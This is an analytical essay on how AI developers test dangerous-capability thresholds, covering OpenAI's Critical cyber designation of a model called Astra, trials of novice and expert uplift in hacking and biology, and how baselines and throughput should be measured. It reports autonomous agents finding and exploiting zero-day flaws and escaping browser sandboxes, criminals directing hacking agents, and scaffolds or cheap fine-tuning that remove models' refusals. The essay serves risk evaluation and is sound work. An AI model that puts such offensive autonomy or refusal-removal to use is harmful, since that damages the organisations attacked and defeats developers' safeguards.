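Even thresholds that don't mention a user involve one, because somebody has to set the model up. OpenAI's framework requires tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract. Evaluators use the highest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffold available. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, evaluators should also fine-tune it, since attackers could.

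OpenAI matches its elicitation to the high end of what it expects attackers to manage. The AI Security Institute accepts that modest elicitation can be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated, so its approach would give different results for different attackers. OpenAI's approach gives one result that should hold for all of them. It may overstate what a novice could get from the model, but that is the safer mistake for an inability claim. OpenAI also regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a model that is below a threshold one month may be above it the next, when someone publishes a better scaffold.

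A threshold such as cyber Critical doesn't specify the attacker whose skill and budget the evaluators should match, so the company has to choose one even for a claim about the model acting autonomously.

### "Without a person guiding each step"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had lost its inability claim but had not yet claimed that Astra had the ability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. This fits the policy in OpenAI's document for regulators, which reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that designation.

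The announcement describes the same level twice, first as a formal pair of conditions and then in a plain-language summary. The summary says Astra can discover unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This is easier to satisfy than the formal wording, "without human intervention", because it excludes only continuous steering rather than all help during the task. Suppose a model can break into hardened browsers only if an expert tells it, once, to abandon a dead end. That model meets the summary but fails the formal condition, because a person intervened without guiding each step.

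The comparison reverses when a company denies that a model has an ability. Saying that a model cannot do something without human intervention is a fairly weak claim, since it could be true of a model that needed one hint. Saying that the model cannot do it without a person guiding each step is a stronger claim, because it also denies that occasional hints would be enough. If OpenAI used the summary as its threshold, placing a model below Critical would be partly a claim about human-AI teams, and OpenAI would have to test lightly assisted agents as well as unassisted ones.

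The summary also leaves out "of all severity levels" and changes "hardened real-world critical systems" to "well-protected systems". It adds "with the right tools and access", which is similar to "tool-augmented", a term from the 2025 framework that OpenAI dropped when it restated the formal conditions in August and September.

This looks like a simplification for general readers, not a new policy. OpenAI printed the formal conditions in the same announcement, and its system card, published two days later, also contains both versions. The way OpenAI tested Astra also suggests that it intends the stricter meaning. But a reader who saw only the summary would misunderstand OpenAI's threshold.

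### What the benchmarks tested

OpenAI based its finding on automated benchmarks and "expert-driven assessments". Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. For each flaw, the agent receives the flawed source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that later fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. A flaw counts as solved if any of five attempts gains full control.

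OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of this material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-day flaws that were not part of the test.

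Nobody helped the model during these runs, but the tests supplied a description of the bug and its patch, which would count as hints if a person gave them halfway through. ExploitBench is therefore evidence only about writing exploits for flaws that someone else has found, which is half of the exploit condition. ExploitGym has the same limit, since each of its 869 challenges comes with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it.

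Sandbox Bench is closer to the condition's wording. OpenAI gave the models the source code of 22 pieces of software similar to those in its internal systems. All but one of the flaws they had to exploit were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. OpenAI notes that its own systems have further layers of protection around this kind of software, so breaking it is an early stage of an attack on a hardened system.

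### What the experts did

According to OpenAI's system card, the company's "expert-driven assessments" were meant to measure what Astra could do without experts' help on the research, not what a team of experts and Astra could do together. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of its research. This ruled out the usual practice, which the card describes as a human researcher directing the agent, giving it ideas to expand on, pointing it at code the researcher knows well and keeping it out of dead ends.

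Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the target, and common research tools such as debuggers. It ran in OpenAI's standard scaffold for coding agents at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, other instances of the model that work on parts of the task.

One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and built an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious web pages. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The other target was the kernel, or core, of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Astra found several unknown flaws there and, within 12 hours, had a working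 attack that raised an ordinary user's privileges.

The request to adapt the browser attack was literally an intervention, but the browser run still counts as autonomous under the earlier test of whether people supplied information about how to do the task. The experts corrected the target, and any attacker would have learned of the problem by trying the exploit on an ordinary copy of the browser. The word "adapt" implied that the existing attack was worth keeping, but Astra would probably have started from it anyway. The kernel run is a clearer case of autonomy, since OpenAI reports no such request there.

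Only the system card says that Astra's first browser success was against a weaker build. The announcement says Astra "combined" several operating-system flaws into one attack, but the card says it found several flaws and used one. OpenAI withheld the products' names and configurations to protect systems that might still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot resolve this discrepancy or judge how hardened the targets were.

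### Does the evidence fit the wording?

The evidence fits the exploit condition well on the absence of human help. The experts worked under stricter rules than the announcement's summary required, and Astra found the flaws in real products itself. This is good evidence for the central part of the condition.

The evidence is thinner for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert-led tests covered two targets. One success on each is enough to show that Astra can do it, but not how reliably or how widely. OpenAI reports how long the successes took but gives no success rate. It also doesn't explain how it interpreted "all severity levels".

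Irregular tested more targets, with mixed results. Its FrontierCyber benchmark gives a model a security goal against current software or hardware, with no planted flaw. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra had a higher success rate from the easy challenges (63% compared with Sol's 14%) to the hard ones (39% compared with 17%). Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" category. Irregular describes no human help during its runs, so these results also measure what the models did alone.

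One flaw Astra found affected the latest release of a widely deployed database system and could let someone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands on it. Astra also exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

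That conclusion seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, which is about hardened targets. Different test conditions may explain this. OpenAI gave Astra web access and, for the expert-led tests, up to 64 subagents and the targets' source code, whereas Irregular's environments had no public internet access. The two may also define "hardened" differently, since the Frontier Model Forum finds no settled standard for the word. The difference makes it harder to use "below Critical" as an inability claim, because a model could be below the threshold under one evaluator's definition and above it under another's.

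There was less evidence for the campaign condition. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of Irregular's 10 end-to-end scenarios, but it scored 52% on tasks that test whether a model can avoid detection, and its predecessor, Sol, scored 51%. If a hardened target includes people or software watching for intruders, Astra was only about as good as Sol at an important part of the job. Its success on Zero Energy, three months after the finding, is closer to a campaign against a hardened network, though that network had no security team. OpenAI didn't specify which condition Astra met, but its plain-language summary and most of its evidence match the exploit condition.

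OpenAI was still probably right to designate Astra Critical. A model needs to meet only one condition, and the 2025 framework calls for a judgement based on all the evidence rather than a pass mark. Waiting for proof on "many" systems would also have meant developing the model for longer without the safeguards that the Critical level requires.

### The models that stay below

The same wording is less reassuring for a model that OpenAI rates below Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which under the formal conditions means that Sol cannot develop such exploits, or run such attacks, without human intervention. The rating doesn't rule out that an expert who pointed Sol at promising code and steered it away from dead ends could get as far as Astra did alone. OpenAI says researchers normally use agents this way, but the Critical level doesn't require anyone to test a model that way.

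There is a case for drawing the line at autonomy. OpenAI reserves Critical for unprecedented dangers, and skilled people have been finding zero-day flaws for decades. An attack that depends on an expert is also limited by the expert's time, while the Frontier Model Forum observes that an autonomous system could work continuously against many targets at once. Autonomy is also easier to test, since OpenAI could run its assessment with a few of its own staff and no volunteers.

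When OpenAI planned safeguards for Astra, it considered both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and asked whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money and effort that an attack takes. Its safeguards cover misuse by people as well as unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI therefore considers users, but only after a threshold about the model alone has determined which level of safeguards applies. A model that was nearly useless alone against hardened targets but very useful to experts would get the safeguards for High.

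OpenAI may change this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would revise the framework to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate. If the new version copied Microsoft's wording and described a model that enables experts to attack hardened targets, Astra would presumably stay Critical, because an expert could let it run. Sol's level would depend on a trial in which experts used it.

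## What must be tested if the attacker is a lone novice?

Several published thresholds concern people with little training, and there is a practical reason to test those thresholds first. Goemans and colleagues describe each risk model, a specific way that harm could come about, by its attacker, method and target. They advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They infer that an AI model that cannot enable even these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Their worked example is a technical non-expert, like the data analyst, who looks for flaws in critical infrastructure.

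Novices are also numerous, so small gains for each can add up. If the model makes novices dangerous, the inability argument fails, and the developer can skip testing anyone else.

Finding that novices are harmless with a model's help is weaker evidence that experts are too. The inference works fairly well if uplift means rising to a higher tier of attacker, as Goemans and colleagues define it. A model must supply a junior security professional's skills to raise the analyst to that level, and much rarer skills to raise an experienced professional to the level of a state's hackers. A model that lacks the common skills will seldom have the rare ones.

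But attackers don't need to change tier to do more damage. The lopsided model in the eight-step example left the novice's chance of success at 1% but more than doubled the expert's. The expert is easier to help because he needs help with fewer steps. Goemans and colleagues partly concede this point by leaving to later research a framework that would also count larger and more frequent attacks.

A developer who wants to use novice results to draw conclusions about experts must therefore also show that the model has no strengths that only a skilled person could use. Scores on separate steps of the task can support this claim, because they would distinguish a model that is mediocre at every step from one that is strong at some and weak at others. If the model's abilities are uneven, the developer has shown only that novices using it can be ruled out as a threat.

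### Chatbots, then agents

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested the same hacking challenges in two ways. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to study lower-skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and technically trained people attempted challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half of them could use chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they had up to eight hours.

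The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to most results. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them carry out each task.

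The trial is weaker evidence for an inability claim than these results suggest. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times, so the trial probably missed some uplift that an inability claim has to count. Eight hours is also much less than the several weeks that Goemans and colleagues allow a novice.

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made programming agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The runs count as autonomous because the researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge and the researchers stepped in only to get around processes that had hung.

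| | A person asks a chatbot | An agent gets the goal and works by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Models of August 2025 | Few people solved the harder challenges | No test |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No test | The agent solved all the challenges |

Both the models and the way of using them changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. Some evidence suggests that the scaffold, the software around a model, matters by itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how two weeks of work on one leading model's scaffold raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The gain at RAND was far larger, so the newer models probably mattered a good deal too. But RAND also made a much bigger change to the software, moving from a chat window to an agent that can run a command, read the error and try again, while AISI improved a scaffold that was already good.

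An attacker gets both improvements at once, but a developer that wants to rely on an old trial needs to know which mattered more. Running the 2025 models as agents would fill one empty cell of the table and show how far the chatbot trial underestimated what novices could have done at the time. Until someone does that, a trial that gave volunteers only a chat window is poor evidence about the same model inside an agent.

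There are reasons to discount the second result a little. The researchers ran the agent themselves and knew that each challenge had a solution. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. The challenges had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues think such exercises are close to saturation, the point at which every strong model solves all of them. Passing a saturated exercise may still refute an inability claim, but the exercise is too easy to show how strong models differ.

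### What a novice adds to an agent

A novice who uses an agent installs it, names a target, pays the bill and waits. He contributes almost nothing to the attack itself, so in the form with blanks his chance of success is nearly the same as the model's:

P(H | novice, M, R) ≈ P(H | M, R)

For cyberattacks, then, an autonomous test is a fairly good test of what a lone novice could do with AI. On Zero Energy, for example, a novice could have typed the only instruction the agents received. But the range was unlike most companies' networks. Help Net Security notes that it had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. An agent might find those harder or easier to attack.

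Some criminals already work this way. According to PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026), the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed control panels for Cairn that were probably in malicious use. Cairn is a publicly available system that takes a target and an objective and then directs AI agents to break in. ČT24's *Čínský hacker napadl stovku západních webů. Práci za něj odvedli AI agenti* describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who got into the websites of more than a hundred large companies with instructions only about a hundred Chinese characters long. The agents attacked more than 1,200 sites, and a successful break-in usually took about 23 hours and cost about $50. If all the break-ins came from those 1,200 targets, roughly one attempt in twelve worked. At that price, the $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues allow a novice would pay for about twenty successes.

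Snorre Fagerland, who led NorForge's investigation, thinks such systems let people without much knowledge do harm. He may well be right, but this case doesn't prove it, because skilled hackers can write short prompts too. The damage is also uncertain, since neither Fagerland nor Reuters could establish how much data the intruder took, and one victim said the affected site held only product support information.

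A June 2026 case looks closer to the lone novice. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that an inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies while the agents did the legwork, but left gaping holes in his own work. An agent can evidently get a novice into a network without making him careful, which matters if the harm in question requires staying hidden for months.

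Skill still helps people who use agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. These sessions were ordinary programming, not hacking.

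Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over 36 challenges in November 2025. According to its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, elite teams with agents were 4.1 times as fast as elite teams without them, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. This is the opposite of RAND's tentative finding that novices gain more than technical people, and it counts further against treating novices as the group a model helps most. Both results are weak, because RAND's difference was on one easy chain, and the contest's teams chose whether to use agents, so the two kinds of team may have differed in other ways.

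If novices mostly get in an agent's way, an autonomous test overestimates what the two can do together, which is a safe error. The test is unsafe if it misses useful help that a novice can give, such as keeping track of passwords that the agent loses. A small randomised comparison of runs with and without a novice would reveal such help. If the agent does no better with a novice than alone, the automated runs are enough.

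### At the laboratory bench

Biology is different because somebody has to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest and longest trial of how much language models help novices in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

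Each participant worked alone on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and didn't tell them which materials to use. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Given their assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a modest hindrance, and 2.62, well over a doubling.

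This trial doesn't prove that the models of 2025 could not help novices make a virus. On the absolute reading, about one novice in twenty completed the core tasks with the models' help. These were simplified tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, so it doesn't follow that one novice in twenty could make a dangerous virus. On the marginal reading, the trial found no clear uplift, but it had little power to detect any. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The uncertainty around the main result is wide enough that the models could have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%.

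An inability claim should therefore be based on the upper end of the interval. This trial supports the claim that AI made success on a typical task no more than about 2.6 times as likely, but not the claim that AI made no difference.

Trials with volunteers are bad at showing that novices very rarely succeed. If none of *n* novices succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 77 novices, that is about 4%. To show that fewer than one novice in a thousand could succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 volunteers and no successes.

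Measuring progress through the steps is more practical. Hong and colleagues also did this, and people with the models were ahead at 21 of 22 stages. They also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. These results are better evidence of some uplift than the main outcome is of none, though a person can reach a later step without producing a virus.

According to the session records, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. About 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded a photograph to them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what good technique looks like.

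Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. By contrast, AISI reports, without giving figures, that novices with a model could complete hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. People are gaining experience with AI, and newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis that went wrong in the trial. But the trial may have made the task too easy in one respect, since a real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials himself.

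### Why the automated test misleads in biology

An AI model tested alone in Hong and colleagues' laboratory would have scored zero because it cannot do the physical work, and so would the genome models behind the new bacteriophages. The claim that a model cannot make a virus this way on its own is therefore true, but nearly useless for judging what a novice could do with its help. The novice can do the lab work using the model's knowledge, and a developer can find out how well this works only by testing the two together.

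Evaluators can test the knowledge without a laboratory, but the results are quite different from those of laboratory tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)*, novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer, with and without AI models. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, and average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. AISI similarly found that non-experts writing instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible set with AI than with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

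Paper tests like these can still support an inability claim if novices fail them, because someone who can't choose the right materials with a model's help is unlikely to get far in the laboratory. But novices using 2025 models did not fail, so a developer of a stronger model can hardly expect a paper test to settle the question and will need a laboratory trial.

Robots may eventually let AI agents do laboratory work themselves, as they already do computer work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent programs a liquid-handling machine, and reports that agents matched or exceeded human experts across its tasks. In *WetRobo* (2026), a coding agent controlled a robot through three basic laboratory operations and repeated one successfully in a second laboratory. The trials used only one agent and one model and did not include a long procedure. For now, a lone novice would also need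 the robot and a laboratory to put it in. If he could rent both, a developer could learn almost as much about his abilities with AI from an automated test that included the robot as from an automated hacking test.

### Does a novice need only limited elicitation?

Goemans and colleagues advise that modest elicitation can be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, because they define a shortfall in elicitation as less effort than the attacker could foreseeably manage. A novice cannot fine-tune a model or write a good scaffold, so evaluators need not do either.

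This made more sense in 2024, when they wrote it. They described building an agent as something for an attacker with technical skills, who might use a programming toolkit. But they also define the novice as having commercial AI models and basic AI-enabled tools, and in 2026 such tools include agents that experts have built and anybody can install. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, study one made for hacking, CAI, which is meant to spare beginners the complicated tools that usually put them off.

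A novice's lack of skill now limits only part of what he can get out of a model. He still writes his own prompts and decides when to give up, but the scaffold contains other people's expertise. Evaluators should therefore use the best agent a novice could download or buy, and limit elicitation only by using the prompts a novice would write, as RAND did with Claude Code.

Better scaffold software also lets a novice do more with a small budget. AISI's best scaffold used about 13% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary one to reach a 25% success rate on AISI's cyber tasks. If somebody published that scaffold, a novice with $1,000 could do work that would otherwise cost nearly $8,000.

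The same goes for safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a scaffold can get a model to give help it would refuse without the scaffold. When a company releases a model's weights, as Reflection did with the model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), anyone can modify the model, and AISI finds that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals from such models. One skilled person can do this and share the result with any number of unskilled people.

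A lone novice can't use some of the strongest elicitation methods. Goemans and colleagues point out that states may have private collections of software flaws to train a model on, which a novice won't get unless they leak. The novice also has no expert to notice when the agent is on the wrong path. If evaluators assumed these advantages, they could call a model dangerous when used by a novice, even though it is dangerous only when used by attackers with more skill or resources.

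Evaluators can save work by starting with the strongest elicitation they have, including expert prompts. If the model still fails at a cyberattack, the claim about novices is fairly secure, and the developer needs volunteers only for the small check on whether novices add something. If the model succeeds, evaluators can repeat the test with naive prompts and a public agent to see how much of that success a novice could have achieved. In biology, this procedure settles only the part of the work done on a screen.

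A claim about novices also goes out of date faster than the old picture of an unskilled attacker suggests, because novices can use enhancements that other people publish. Goemans and colleagues recommend following leaderboards and developer communities to see which enhancements people are using, though they accept that some people will keep their improvements secret. This advice is meant for the most demanding kind of elicitation, but it applies equally to novices.

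## What must be tested if the attackers are a skilled group?

If the attackers are skilled, a developer must test how often they succeed without the model as well as with it. A novice who uses a model to break into the water company couldn't have got in without it, so the model accounts for almost all of his success, but a professional might have got in anyway. The expert in the eight-step example succeeds 17% of the time with no model, so a developer learns little about the model just by watching him break in with it.

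If experts use the model as well as they can and still almost never succeed, the model's contribution must also be small, since it can't exceed what they achieve with it. An inability claim about experts using the model then holds on both the absolute and the marginal reading. Success is harder to interpret, because professionals already commit many kinds of cyberattack without the model.

A skilled group can also benefit from a model that is bad at nearly everything. Suppose several specialists can do seven of the eight steps with probability 0.95 each, but none of them understands the water company's industrial controllers, so they manage that step with probability 0.1. Their chance of completing the attack is about 7% (0.95⁷ × 0.1). A model that can do only the controller step, with probability 0.9, would raise that chance to 63%, even though it would almost never finish the attack alone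 and would be no use to a novice who can't do the other seven steps. Evaluators would have to test the steps separately to detect this, and would also have to ask which specialist a group is most likely to lack.

### The total or the difference?

When professionals can already commit the crime unaided, an inability claim under the absolute reading is false whatever the model can do, so a board can't use it to tell a dangerous model from a useless one. A supporter of this reading can point out that the water company's customers suffer the same harm whether or not the attackers needed AI, and that the reading requires no guess about what the attackers would have done without it.

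The absolute reading works better for harms that experts can't yet cause. If nobody can build a certain new pathogen without AI, the baseline is zero and the two readings give the same number. OpenAI's Critical level in biology may come close to this case where it applies to experts developing a highly dangerous new threat.

For dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favors the marginal reading. It recommends stating the increase as a difference rather than a ratio, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the eight-step example, the lopsided model multiplies the analyst's chance of success by about 290 and the expert's by only 2.3, but the expert gains slightly more in percentage points (21 against 19). A developer who ranked attackers by the ratio would worry about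 the analyst and overlook the expert.

The marginal reading is weak because its baseline is unclear. "Without the model" could mean without any AI, with the AI that the same company has already released, or with its rivals' models as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* does not settle which is meant, but warns that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

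*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts existing models as a baseline. It holds that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and that a model well below the closed frontier needs only light checks. But it acknowledges that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm the model could cause later.

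A series of such comparisons can hide a large change. Suppose ten successive models each raise the expert's chance by three percentage points over the last. Each developer could truthfully report a small uplift, while the expert went from 17% to 47%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that outsiders can't easily add up the results because developers use different baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model but not weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that publishes weights because a rival's closed model is just as capable may therefore make a temporary ability permanent.

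Defenders of the marginal reading can answer most of this by fixing the baseline at a date so that it can't rise over time, as OpenAI does when it compares novices with people who had only the tools of 2021. But a developer may then have to count as uplift an ability that attackers already get from someone else's model, even though withholding its own model would change little.

The complaint that attackers could do this with another model anyway has some force, but it belongs in a different argument. An inability claim concerns what people can do with a model, while the complaint is a reason to think that releasing the model would make little difference. A safety case should state that reason separately so that a reviewer can check whether the other model will stay available. For skilled groups, the most useful claim is therefore about how much the model adds to a fixed and dated baseline,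 published together with what the group can do in total. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends something similar for trials, replacing the label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and what the comparison group had.

### Thirty days or five

Both readings have so far counted successes per attempt. Skilled attackers make many attempts, and a model may help them mainly by making each one quicker. Suppose the expert needs 30 days for one attempt at the eight-step attack, and the expert with the lopsided model needs 5. Over a period T, with t days per attempt and a chance of success P:

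Expected successes = (T / t) × P

| | Expert alone | Expert with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Days per attempt | 30 | 5 |
| Attempts in 360 days | 12 | 72 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 17% | 38% |
| Expected successes in 360 days | about 2 | about 27.5 |
| Chance of at least one success in 360 days | 89% | nearly 100% |

The model makes each attempt 2.3 times as likely to succeed. Because the expert also makes six times as many attempts, successes per year rise nearly 14-fold. If the model only saved time, and each attempt still succeeded 17% of the time, the expert would expect about 12 successes a year instead of 2. But a trial that gave everyone plenty of time and recorded only who succeeded would show no uplift.

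The last row measures a different harm, the probability of at least one break-in at a water company during the year. That was already likely, and the model adds only about 11 percentage points. But the model greatly increases the number of companies that lose control of their systems. The H in an inability claim therefore has to specify whether the harm is one event or a number of events per year, and R has to include the time available.

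The factor of 14 is a rough upper figure for one person working on one target at a time. Some delays don't depend on the attacker's speed, such as waiting for an employee to open an email. If those delays kept each attempt at 10 days or more, the expert would expect at most about 14 successes, not 27.5. Companies would also repair the flaws he used, and he might run out of easy targets. But an expert who can leave an agent running may attack several companies in parallel, which the calculation leaves out.

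*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates these two effects. Capability uplift is a gain in skill that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift is a gain in the scale and speed of attacks. In the example, the rise from 17% to 38% is roughly a capability uplift, and the cut from 30 days to 5 is a throughput uplift. Throughput uplift is likely to matter more for people who could already carry out the attack. Goemans and colleagues' tier-based definition of uplift would not count this gain, since a faster expert stays in the same tier.

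Rodriguez and colleagues break an attack into stages and ask how much time, labour and knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then look for the stages that hold attackers up and measure how much a model reduces these demands. Their proposed measures include how long a person using the model takes compared with a baseline, and how easily the model repeats the task across targets.

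Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges, allowing up to 30 commands per attempt. It solved 12 of them, none from the hardest group, and succeeded in 16% of all attempts. They concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly assist a high-impact one. The claim about assistance concerns a human-AI team, but the challenge scores come from the model working alone. They also drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, and found that current models mostly gave attackers greater speed and scale. If the attackers are a skilled group, those gains are more worrying than the challenge results, and a success rate can't measure them.

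Cost also limits volume. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, an agent scaffold, found nine genuine flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, so a group could run three agents for the price of one more expert. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces. A professional could probably correct both weaknesses with little effort by checking the agents' findings and operating the interfaces for them, but the study did not test professionals and agents working together.

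### What the NeuroGrid contest can bear

The Hack The Box contest mentioned earlier, called NeuroGrid, ran for 72 hours with 958 human-only and 120 AI-assisted teams. According to Hack The Box, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. This advantage shrank towards the top of the ranking, to 2.84 times in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%, but their advantage in speed grew. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

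This looks like the pattern in the calculation above, where skilled people gain more in throughput than in capability. Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison, but the teams chose their own groups, and people who can set up a hacking agent probably differ from those who can't. Hack The Box also sells training, and its report urges companies to invest in training for people and AI together. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it gives the company a reason to prefer some ways of presenting them.

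The 3.2 figure depends on the method. Hack The Box computed the ratio of solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so a challenge solved by 2% of one group and 0.4% of the other counts as a fivefold difference. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Reports on speed also differ. The organiser found that AI-assisted teams were faster across the whole field, based on median times, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average.

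The figures for the top teams are the most relevant to skilled groups, but they are also the least reliable. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, its elite AI tier consisted of only six teams. And if a human team solves 90% of the challenges, an AI-assisted team can solve at most 1.11 times as many, so part of the decline in the AI advantage towards the top would appear even if agents helped everyone equally.

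It is also unclear how many of the "AI-assisted" teams were teams in the sense that matters here. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry that came fifth with 38 of 45 flags. The entrant solved no challenge by hand, and mostly launched agents, watched for them to stop and prompted them to try something new. The entrant worked more interactively on about five of the roughly thirty solves listed. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), by the makers of CAI, the hacking agent mentioned earlier, claims first place in the same contest and describes CAI as able to work from start to finish with no human intervention and only optional oversight.

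So the result of 36 against 32 may be close to a contest between the best people and the best nearly autonomous agents. According to 0ca, the top human team solved all three challenges that no AI entry solved. If strong professionals had been steering many of the agents, they would probably have solved at least one of those three. The contest shows that teams which chose to enter agents solved more than teams which didn't, and that the fastest of them were very fast. It therefore doesn't show that AI adds little to the best experts, and a developer who cited 1.69 as the most that a model could help a skilled group would be misusing the figure.

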